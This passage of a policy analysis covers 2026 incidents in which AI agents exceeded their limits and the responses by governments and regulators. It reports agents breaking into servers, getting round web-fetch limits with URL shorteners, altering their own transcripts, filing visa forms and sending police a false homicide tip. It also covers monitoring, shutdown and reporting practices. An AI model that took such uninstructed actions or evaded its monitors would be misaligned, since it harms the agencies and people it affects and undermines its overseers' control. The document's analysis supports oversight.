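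In public, Albanese focused on OpenAI, telling reporters that the company had taken "way too long" and that writing to a public mailbox was unacceptable. When a journalist asked how long the government had taken to read the email, he gave the date on which Services Australia told the Signals Directorate. The email had gone unread for about 36 hours, compared with OpenAI's delay of four weeks. The government lost more time after reading it, taking days to understand what kind of event it described.

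### Early notice or complete notice

On 28 September (29 September in Australia), OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which apologised for both the access and its response. The company said it had delayed sharing its findings because it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a full account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner and kept them up to date as it learned more. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised again on 6 October before the Australian parliament's joint committee on AI.

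Waiting has some advantages. A company searching billions of runs will find a lot of odd traffic, most of it harmless, and could swamp an agency with false alarms. First impressions can also be wrong. If OpenAI had written in August that the agent took no personal information and then had to withdraw the statement, Australians would have had less reason to believe its later statements.

The case for writing early is stronger here because only Services Australia could fix the flaw in its server. Exploiting the flaw required no password, so anyone else who found it during those four weeks could have used it too. The agency could also have independently checked OpenAI's account of what the agent had read against any records on the server. Such records may not last, which is another reason to write early.

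Services Australia's staff started testing the flaw on a Monday and confirmed it by the Tuesday, so a false alarm might have taken up only a couple of days of a small team's time. Australia also did not get a complete account by waiting. After four weeks of investigation, OpenAI sent the agency five paragraphs and an offer to talk. It could probably have sent most of this in mid-August, with a note on what it had yet to establish. OpenAI has since set itself deadlines for disclosure.

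Early notice does raise the problem of when to tell the public. The tabled messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. A victim needs time to secure its systems before a weakness becomes public. A government under political pressure might prefer to stay silent for longer. The first warning can go to the victim privately, and the two sides can then agree on a date for telling the public, as software companies and security researchers commonly do.

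Telling Australia sooner would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach. OpenAI told Australia that its current monitoring would have caught the activity and paged staff for urgent review. It has also cut off live internet access in these research environments, where agents now see stored copies of web pages. The second change is more reassuring because it does not depend on anyone responding to an alert.

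### What Australia has done since

Albanese complained directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set up the taskforce that carried out the review. PM&C led it, with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Office of AI, the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. Albanese also referred the matter to the parliamentary committee and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence that the federal police should investigate. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported that the government also told departments to urgently review the security of their outdated computer systems. OpenAI promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response taskforce.

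On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) and cyber incidents involving AI agents, among other things. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) overstated this by announcing that Australia would require AI incident reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review created no duty and set no start date. A developer whose agent entered an Australian government server in December would therefore face much the same lack of AI-specific reporting rules as OpenAI did in June.

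The plans for institutions are firmer. Australia intends to create an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator would come with "significant penalties". The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) had already reported in September that the new laws might require AI companies to report breaches.

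The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence. Hacking laws tend to assume that someone intended to break in. Fischer and Presta note that prosecutors must prove intentional access under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and that they may find nobody who intended anything when an AI system acts by itself. An offence of failing to prevent an intrusion would shift attention to the developer's precautions. It could also give a company that discovers an old breach a new reason to keep quiet, particularly if the victim has noticed nothing, as in this case. A regulator would have to make disclosure the safer choice for the company, by punishing concealment more heavily than the breach itself or by giving credit for prompt notice.

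### Telling another country's government

OpenAI is an American company, and the victim was an Australian agency. No US federal law clearly requires a company to report an agent's escape, according to Fischer and Presta, and Australia was still only considering such a requirement five months after the breach. OpenAI's notice to Services Australia was therefore in effect voluntary, and the company chose when to send it, what to include and where to send it.

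OpenAI had several ways to reach the Australian government. The Guardian reported that Altman met Marles earlier in September, and Marles said that Altman had not mentioned the breach. Whether Altman knew of it by then is unclear. The Signals Directorate, the cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute were also plausible recipients. But there was no agreed recipient with staff on duty who would recognise the message and forward it to everyone else concerned, including, in this case, two state governments. The tip-off inbox could do none of this, and the AI Safety Institute, which might have been expected to understand the significance of an agent getting past blocks, heard nine days after the email.

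A single national contact point would be cheap to set up, and Australia could publish its address without waiting for a treaty or a new law, but this would not compel anyone to use it. The review recommends encouraging frontier developers to establish research, training and safety work in Australia, partly to "maximise leverage" over them. This recommendation reflects how little influence a medium-sized country has over companies based elsewhere. However, a government that is courting a company's investment may find it harder to penalise that company.

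The European Union instead relies on the size of its market. The reporting duty in its AI Act also binds American developers who offer their most powerful models in Europe. Australia could pass a similar law. But if dozens of countries did so separately, a developer handling a fast-moving incident would face dozens of forms and deadlines. Cyber reporting already causes this kind of problem within the United States. Countries could avoid much of it by accepting a common first notice.

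Governments already have some arrangements for contacting one another about computer incidents. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty that Australia and the United States have both joined, requires each member to keep a contact point available at all hours to help with criminal investigations and evidence. The United Nations has kept a global directory of diplomatic and technical contacts for cyber incidents since 2024. Neither arrangement was designed for a private company that needs to tell a foreign agency about its own out-of-control AI agent.

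The most prominent new arrangement is between the United States and China. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Little is public about how the channel works, including what kind of event should trigger it, and by early December there was no public sign that either side had used it. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

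Such a channel could matter most in the first hours after an intrusion, when the victim does not know who is responsible. One of the first things a journalist asked Albanese was whether a state was behind the Medicare breach. Between allies, a phone call could settle the question. If an American developer's AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry, or a Chinese developer's agent broke into an American department, the victim might well take it for espionage and respond accordingly. A quick message explaining that a test had gone wrong could prevent that, if the other side believed it. A government that had been spying could tell the same story, so the message would need evidence, such as the agent's instructions and a record of its actions.

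The developer would have that evidence, and a government can pass on only what it has learned. OpenAI had a record of the Medicare breach by 12 August, but no federal law clearly required it to tell the US government. If the server had been in Beijing, American officials could have had a direct line to their Chinese counterparts and still not known for four weeks that they needed to use it.

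## Anthropic's visa applications and the White House demand for reports

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published an account of unintended actions its Claude models had taken on other organisations' websites. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. The same day, a new White House task force said that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately. Axios headlined its story "Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate", though the demand was probably not a legal mandate.

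### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the behaviour into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic briefed the White House on the government cases and notified each agency involved. It did not name the organisations in its report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

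Anthropic wrote that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than four earlier ones in which Claude had broken into outside organisations' systems. That seems fair for the web forms. The first group is harder to judge. OpenAI's agent had also used a flaw to run commands on the Medicare server, which Australia's prime minister considered serious enough to announce in person, but too few details have been published for outsiders to tell how similar the cases were.

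The 20 visa applications were for nonimmigrant visas, which are for temporary stays. A model filed one in May and the other 19 followed in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). If Anthropic had noticed the first application right away, it would have had more than two months to fix the test before the other 19.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that had been on sale for about nine months, sent the false police tip. Its task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page described an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model filled in the form as though it were a witness, claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a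 False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page contained no description of the perpetrator.

Anthropic acknowledged that its instructions forbade Claude to sign up or log in anywhere, buy anything, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but did not tell it to leave forms alone. This shows the weakness of relying on a list of prohibitions, since most people given the same list would have understood that they should not invent evidence in a murder case. The federal definition of a control incident, published a week later, covers implicit limits as well as explicit ones, so the tip could qualify even though the model broke no written rule.

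The police website flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), by the American broadcaster ABC News, reports that officials did not explain why. The tip could have wasted detectives' time or given a family false hope if it had got through. The police department told technology companies to take "all appropriate steps necessary" to stop their systems sending false information to law enforcement. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials also met Anthropic's representatives. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour.

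### When it happened, when Anthropic found it and when the police heard

Hoefer uses the tip to distinguish several ways of measuring delay that people tend to confuse when they complain that a company was slow. The count can start when the event happens, when the developer detects it, or when the developer tells the affected party. The model submitted the tip at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. According to what Anthropic told the police, it discovered the submission 72 days later, on 28 September. The police heard about it on 7 October, nine days after that.

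The same dates can be set out for other incidents of 2026:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer detected it | When the developer told the affected party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
| Claude's visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | By early October | Early October |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters an outside system | January | August | By 9 September |
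| OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 72 days before detection. The nine days between detection and reporting were within Anthropic's control, though it may have spent them checking the finding and looking for related cases.

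Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) suggests why detection takes so long. The July search that found the first three break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, but it missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth break-in in it, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review.

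Anthropic reported on 9 September that this larger search had found no other cases of similar or worse severity. It detected the false tip 19 days later. This does not contradict the report, because Anthropic regards the tip as less severe than a break-in. But a search designed to find break-ins may miss a model that only fills in a web form, even if the form goes to the police. Developers therefore have to decide what to look for before they search, and the affected organisations may care about different things.

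The date of detection is also ambiguous. In a search like Anthropic's, it could mean the day a scan flagged the transcript, the day Claude reviewed it, or the day a person read it and understood what had happened. If a law sets a deadline from "discovery" without specifying which of these it means, companies will decide for themselves.

Outsiders usually have only the developer's word for the date. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked whether anyone at the company or its contractor Irregular had observed anomalous activity in the test environments before 23 July, whether anyone had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. The office pointed out that Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter, of 10 August, had not addressed the question.

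A deadline could instead run from the event. This would give companies a strong reason to search their records, but it would also punish them for failing to report things they could not reasonably have known. A modest alternative is to run the deadline from discovery and require every report to give the dates of the event, its discovery and the report, with evidence for each. An authority could then see whether a company was slow to notice the event or slow to report it, and whether either delay was getting shorter over several reports.

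### From a private framework to a public demand

The Trump administration had been working on AI oversight since June, when an executive order called for officials to draw up a voluntary framework with developers, according to Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. They had not finished when the Hugging Face break-in happened. The framework had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on such a model. The White House also planned to keep the framework secret, and the companies involved were essentially relying on their memory of what officials had shown them.

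On 29 September, Trump hosted the heads of leading AI companies at the White House, where they signed an accord on policing themselves. He called it a "constitution" and said it was "morally binding". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took part, a day after his company discovered the false tip.

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and leads it with three other officials, Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael. Responding to Anthropic's report five days later, the task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reported that it also told companies to cooperate with law enforcement, and that it called the requirement "not optional". The leaders warned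 AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

Anthropic had told the White House and the affected agencies about its cases before the task force made this demand, so the demand cannot have caused the disclosure that prompted it. It might still influence other companies, but they could conclude either that the government expects prompt reports or that a company which reports on itself will receive a public rebuke.

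The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it agreed that the president's science advisers would write a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". It also agreed that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, would run a working group on the accord. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Bloomberg obtained.

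### The process Emil Michael has to design

The task force assigned Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to build a reporting system meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. (The administration calls the Department of Defense the "Department of War.") The assignment came six days after the task force demanded immediate reports, so companies had to comply before the government had decided how it would receive the reports.

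The list of events also fits poorly with the cases that prompted it. Nobody hacked or jailbroke the models that filed the visa applications and the police tip, and the State Department reported no breach. Both cases would have to go under "other issues". A process written mainly by people focused on attacks could easily leave them out, so it would help if Michael made a model's uninstructed actions a separate category.

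He also has to decide who warns the affected party. Anthropic notified each agency itself. If companies come to believe that one report to the federal government fulfills their duty, a state or city agency could be warned later than it is now. The process could avoid this by requiring the company to state in its federal report when it warned the affected party.

The task force's 120 days to finish the process end on 12 February 2027, and in early December it was less than halfway through them. Federal agencies had published two relevant documents in the meantime, but neither creates the kind of channel the task force promised. One is voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA issued the day after the task force's first meeting, and the other is a report on NIST's May workshop, which more than 400 people attended. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced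 the report on 2 November, still lists incident information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. The task force has also urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

### Whether the demand binds anyone

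The government can punish a company for failing to report only if a law required the company to report. Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires a company to report an agent's escape, and a task force cannot create such a duty by announcing one. An agency would normally have to issue a rule under authority from Congress. Trump himself described the accord as only morally binding, and the agencies' guidance is voluntary. On this evidence, the word "must" in the task force's statement had no legal force of its own.

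In October 2023 President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to order developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but he could try a similar one under the same law. Companies might argue in court that a law on defence production does not cover incidents such as a model filing a visa form.

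The government could also require reports through its contracts. The Pentagon already requires many of its contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and Michael's department could add control incidents to its contracts with AI companies. The government could enforce such a clause against companies that had signed it, but not against developers without federal contracts. Officials would also have to write the clause broadly to cover tests unrelated to the government's own work.

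Criminal law is a weaker threat in cases like Anthropic's. Federal visa fraud and false statement offences generally require that a person acted knowingly, and nobody at Anthropic is known to have wanted the model to file anything. Prosecutors would have a better case against an employee who learned of an incident and then lied to investigators about it.

The administration has stronger means of pressure than these. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that effectively forced it to deactivate two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the White House justified the directive by saying Anthropic had made its Mythos model available to an entity abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. The dispute was also about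 relations between the company and the administration, and one source said the two spoke "different languages".

Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they would be a poor fit as a penalty for notifying the Philadelphia police nine days late. But a company that had seen two products disappear from the market within days would think carefully before ignoring the task force, whatever its lawyers thought of the demand. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill will probably report. The demand puts much less pressure on a small testing contractor or a foreign developer, and either could be the first to know about an incident.

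### A bill in Congress

Congress could impose the missing duty. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for hearings after Anthropic disclosed its first three break-ins. "We can't run AI safety on the honor system," she wrote. She is among the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act (the Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act). According to CFO Dive, a business news site, the bill would let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict an advanced model's development or deployment after finding in writing that the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk".

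This power would give the government a clearer legal basis for stopping a model than the export controls it used in June, and the requirement for a written finding would give a company something to contest. It would not replace a duty to report, because officials can find a model dangerous only if they know what it has done, and for most of 2026 they depended on developers to tell them. The visa applications and the false tip would also fall far short of an imminent catastrophe, so learning from such cases would require a law with a much lower threshold for reporting than for suspension.

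The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Until a law passes, members can write letters like Casar's, which companies may answer selectively. A committee can issue a subpoena only with the support of its chair or a majority, and a subpoena usually helps only when members already know there is something to ask about.

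### Whether the White House should lead

Speed is the best argument for a White House lead. The task force demanded reports five days after Trump created it. Congress passed a law on cyber incident reporting for critical infrastructure in March 2022, and CISA took two years just to propose the detailed rules. Several developers' agents had already entered other organisations' systems by October 2026, and a reporting process that began in 2029 would have been little help with those cases or the ones likely to follow.

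The White House can also coordinate agencies that do not normally work together. Anthropic's cases involved federal, state and local bodies, and the Medicare breach had shown what happens when nobody knows which office to notify. A task force led by senior intelligence and defence officials can give companies one point of contact and tell agencies to respond. It can change the process after a few months if the first version produces too many trivial reports. A statute is much harder to change, so a poorly chosen reporting threshold could last for years.

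The first objection to an improvised approach is that companies can interpret "immediately" and "incident" differently. A cautious company might report every odd web request while a less cautious one reported nothing, and both could say they had complied. Officials could decide after the event whose conduct was unacceptable. That discretion is especially troubling when the administration is in a continuing dispute with one of the companies. Anthropic and the Pentagon have clashed over military use of Claude, and the official designing the reporting process works at the Pentagon. He may handle the reports fairly, but a company has reason to hesitate before reporting its failures to a department it is in dispute with.

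The June export controls suggest that a sudden federal action can have wider effects than officials intended. Dozens of prominent security leaders warned that the controls could weaken American cyber defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said the administration had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". The reporting demand is much milder. But if companies come to expect bad news to bring another order like the export controls, they will have a reason to search their own records less thoroughly for incidents, and outsiders will find it difficult to prove that detection was delayed.

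An arrangement run from the White House may also be secret and short-lived. The September framework was never meant for publication, and other developers cannot learn what to check from reports that only a few officials see. A later president could end the arrangement as easily as Trump ended Biden's reporting order.

On balance, the White House was right to act before Congress did, because the need was immediate and a temporary channel imposes little burden. Michael could remove several objections by publishing a definition, a deadline for a short first notice and the name of the office that will receive it. He could also place that office outside the Pentagon, perhaps at CISA, which already receives reports of cyber incidents. Only Congress can create a lasting duty to report for companies that find something serious in their transcripts and would otherwise stay silent.

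## The American agencies' guidance on incident response

The US government's fullest advice on control incidents is *Key Practices*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the agencies were especially concerned with unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The agents that entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal mostly fit that description.

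Much of the advice comes from cybersecurity, and so did the federal government's earlier work on AI incidents.

### From attacks on AI to failures of AI

In 2024 CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which companies and governments share information about cyber threats, ran two tabletop exercises. In these exercises, participants talk through their response to an invented emergency. Microsoft hosted the first in Virginia in June. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, hosted the second in San Francisco in September, with a scenario set in the financial sector. CISA used the lessons in its JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook of January 2025, which explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI-related cyber incidents and what CISA may do with it.

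The playbook treated AI incidents as cyber incidents. Its definition, which Raunak and Cihon later showed to NIST's workshop, covers occurrences that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, other systems it enables or creates, or information stored on any of them. The theft of a model's weights fits this definition well, but the visa applications don't, because they involved no breach. Read literally, the definition doesn't fit even the Hugging Face break-in well, because the computers at risk belonged to another company and did not depend on OpenAI's agents. CISA could still have handled the break-in as an ordinary cyber incident, but its responders would have started by looking for an attacker.

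The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federal capacity to respond when AI systems fail, whatever the cause. It proposed adding this capacity to existing incident response doctrine. NIST was to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that standards, response frameworks and "fly-away kits", the portable equipment response teams take to a site, would cover AI. The plan also proposed that CISA revise its response playbooks so that federal security chiefs would consult their agencies' chief AI officers. The plan did not require companies to report anything.

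NIST took up its task at a workshop on 14 May 2026, which it announced as a response to a new class of incidents in which AI systems are "both targets and sources of risk". Raunak and Cihon asked the 400 or more participants whether AI incidents were really different and whether existing guidance was sufficient. Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote in his keynote abstract, printed in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), that AI creates new kinds of incident and changes the frequency, scale and character of familiar ones, such as fraud.

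Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, argues more firmly that cyber frameworks do not adequately deal with systems whose reasons for a decision nobody can observe and whose abnormal behaviour nobody can control. A company that cannot tell how far a problem extends may shut down much more than it needs to. The frameworks Japan AISI criticises include SP 800-61, NIST's standard guideline for responding to cyber incidents, which NIST (2025) had revised only a year before the workshop.

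Raunak and Cihon proposed updating cybersecurity practices for attacks on AI and producing recommendations for responding to AI misuse and malfunction, particularly where they threaten national security or public safety. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The October guidance deals with agents that exceed their limits without instruction, a narrower problem than either proposal covered.

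NIST published its report on the workshop, IR 8621, on 2 November, after the guidance had come out. NIST describes harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions" in its summary of the report, whereas the slides in May had named only misuse and malfunction. The participants had found gaps in both preparedness and response. The main areas for future work suggest where these lie:

- NIST's cyber incident guidelines, including SP 800-61, need updating for AI.
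- Model developers may need new resources to help them prepare for incidents.
- Monitoring and the collection of evidence need more work.
- Organisations need better ways of sharing information about incidents.
- Developers, the companies that deploy their models, and users need a clearer division of responsibilities.

NIST's summary gives no dates for any of this. The last item is probably the hardest for a standards body to settle, because it also depends on contracts and liability law.

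### Preparing people as well as systems

The ten practices fall into five stages, which the agencies adapted from NIST's cybersecurity guidance.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place<br>2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected behaviour<br>4. Test and protect the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence<br>6. Limit the damage and stop the agents |
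| Recover | 7. Check and improve containment before agents restart |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with those affected<br>9. Tell the government<br>10. Inform the public |

The technical controls are mostly standard security measures, such as giving an agent only the access its task requires and restricting its network connections. The agencies add that companies should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often, and should be able to stop the agents quickly.

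The second practice includes drills, which should cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. Reporting is easy to leave out, because a technical team can rehearse shutting down an agent without rehearsing the call to the organisation the agent has broken into. A drill can be simple. In-Q-Tel, for example, offers a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting.

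OpenAI's alert of 27 June would make a good exercise scenario. On-call staff would have to decide whether to stop the test, and the organiser could see whether the news reached the people in charge, as it failed to do at OpenAI. In its presentation to the NIST workshop, Google described a central hub that could help with this by keeping the shared record of an incident, running the main communication channels and notifying executives.

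Companies should also set criteria in advance for recognising control incidents and near misses and for scoring their severity. The agencies name two factors in severity: the actions the agent took without instruction and the degree of impact on internal or external systems. The first factor matters because most existing scales measure only harm. Since 2016, US agencies have scored cyber incidents from 0 to 5 by their likely effect on areas such as public safety, national security and the economy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* rates 13 categories of harm on five levels, the lowest of which, "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm. Both scales would probably place the agents' takeover of OpenAI's package store near the bottom, although it was the clearest warning of the break-in that followed within days.

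Another recommendation is to create a channel through which outsiders can report control incidents to the developer. Two of the organisations that Claude entered had not noticed, so a channel would not have helped them. Hugging Face's staff had found the name of an OpenAI server, and a channel might have helped them if they had recognised the name.

The agencies also recommend partnerships with independent auditors and evaluators. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic already rely too heavily on a few little-known nonprofits, such as METR and Redwood Research, and should use established cybersecurity firms. But OpenAI had CrowdStrike check its key findings on Hugging Face, and METR discovered what the agents had been after. An ordinary forensic firm is better at establishing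 how an intruder got in, but may have little experience working out why a model kept going. A developer would do well to hire both kinds of organization before an incident, since OpenAI took eight days after announcing its involvement to agree terms with METR and Redwood.

### Keeping the evidence

Companies cannot preserve evidence of behaviour they never noticed, so the agencies recommend monitoring agents and testing the monitors. Johnson reports that they caution against relying only on other AI systems for this. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems because people cannot read the volume of data that agents produce. A realistic compromise is to have AI systems read everything and people examine every severe alert and a random sample of the rest. People can also misjudge alerts, as OpenAI's on-call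 staff did in June.

According to Hoefer's summary of the advice, after an incident the company should preserve the evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, look for the root cause and write an after-action report. He adds that the logs should be tamper-resistant. In practice, this means sending records, as they are created, to a separate system where the agent has no permission to change them. The precaution seems justified, because METR found that OpenAI's agents had altered some of their own transcripts.

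Evidence about agents is also harder to replace than evidence about most software. An engineer can often reproduce a software bug by running the program again with the same input, but an agent with the same model and instructions may do something different the next time. If a company loses the original record, it may never find out why the agent did something it shouldn't have. The record therefore has to include the model version, its instructions, its written reasoning, the tools it could use and the state of the test environment.

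Preserving this evidence can conflict with restoring systems. When OpenAI rebuilt its compromised package store in July, it erased the messages the agents had left there. Digital forensics teams usually disconnect a machine and copy its contents before wiping it. This may take some hours, a delay that a company should be willing to accept for a test environment. A hospital or an electricity company that depended on the affected system would have a stronger case for restoring service first.

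### Stopping and restarting

The agencies encourage companies to write "shut down policies" that govern when to take a model or a test offline, according to Johnson. They also recommend setting out the intended response to particular scenarios and enforcing it automatically. An engineer on call at night may be reluctant to end an expensive test over an ambiguous alert, particularly if colleagues are waiting for the results. A rule written beforehand makes that decision easier, and an automatic stop removes it, although some tests will end for no good reason.

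Before agents resume work, the company should verify and strengthen its containment. Blocking the route that agents used last time is a sensible start, but without verification the company could miss other routes. In July, OpenAI's agents found another one within about three days. A company could restart with a small number of agents and watch them closely before allowing hundreds to run.

The agencies also want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once somebody has explained the risks to them. Executives, unlike junior engineers, can accept the cost of a delay on the company's behalf, but they may also have the most to lose from a late product. Requiring their approval makes more sense for restarting than for pausing, because waiting for an executive to respond could let an agent run for several more hours. Anybody on duty should therefore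 be able to stop a test, with a senior person's approval needed to restart it.

### Whom to tell

Reporting is listed last of the five stages, but the agencies write that organisations should consult and apply the practices continuously throughout an incident. A company that finished its recovery before telling anybody would repeat OpenAI's mistake in the Medicare case.

The first of the agencies' three reporting practices is that the company should "coordinate" with affected parties. This involves more than sending a notice, because each side usually holds evidence that the other lacks, as OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered when they compared stolen credentials. They also need to agree on who will cancel passwords, who will close the weakness, and when they can safely discuss it in public.

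Hoefer describes channels through which companies can share information about incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. He does not mention a deadline or explain how the three agencies divide the work, and neither do Johnson, Hale or the NSA in its own announcement. The practices are voluntary, so a company would face no penalty under them for reporting late. The agencies have different jobs. CISA is the natural recipient of an urgent notice about a break-in. The NSA could help establish whether a foreign state was involved. NIST writes standards, so it has more use for a finished analysis than for an urgent notice.

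Other proposals and rules set more specific deadlines. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering an incident. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment and would have legal authority to obtain information about the cause. The federal rule on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies will set deadlines of 72 hours for a substantial incident and 24 hours for a ransom payment, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule missed its September date and was still waiting for White House review in November, when Mascellino wrote *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

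Emil Michael's reporting process for the White House task force could add another office for developers to notify. Unless he builds on the agencies' existing channels, a developer dealing with an escaped agent may have to work out which of four offices to contact. Having one office take the first report and pass it to the others would avoid this.

The tenth practice, sharing information publicly, is separate from notifying government, so a confidential message to CISA would not satisfy it. Small testing contractors and foreign developers may have no regular contact with the agencies, and a public account may be their only way to learn what to look for. Johnson reports that many researchers at the frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer of 2026. Few people would read that many accounts, so companies could publish totals for minor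 cases and full reports only for serious or new ones.

### Whether voluntary practices can work

A company can ignore all ten practices without breaking any law. The NSA (2026) "strongly" encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt them, and calls them particularly important for people who defend military and other national security systems. Encouragement will have more effect on companies already inclined to be careful than on those that believe their competitors are saving money by doing without drills, outside auditors and pauses.

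One advantage of the voluntary approach is that it let the agencies act quickly. They published the practices three months after the Hugging Face break-in, whereas the cyber reporting rule was still unfinished more than four years after Congress passed the law behind it. They can also revise the text as they learn more, and they expect new technical solutions to change the details.

Voluntary standards sometimes gain legal force later. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework was voluntary when it was published in 2014. Trump ordered federal agencies to use it in 2017, and the following year Ohio gave companies that followed it, or certain similar standards, a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches. The new practices could also gain legal force through contracts, insurance policies or court cases about whether a developer took reasonable care. This took several years for the Framework, and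 it would be more likely for the new practices if they were precise enough for a judge or an insurer to check whether a developer had followed them.

The agencies have not yet defined control incidents consistently. *Key Practices* covers agents that break limits set by their operator, whether or not anyone outside is affected. In its press release, however, the NSA describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" that fall outside the user's intent. A company that relied on the press release might decide that the takeover of an internal package store did not qualify. The NSA could fix this by using the definition in *Key Practices*, which it had already agreed to.

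### Severity scores

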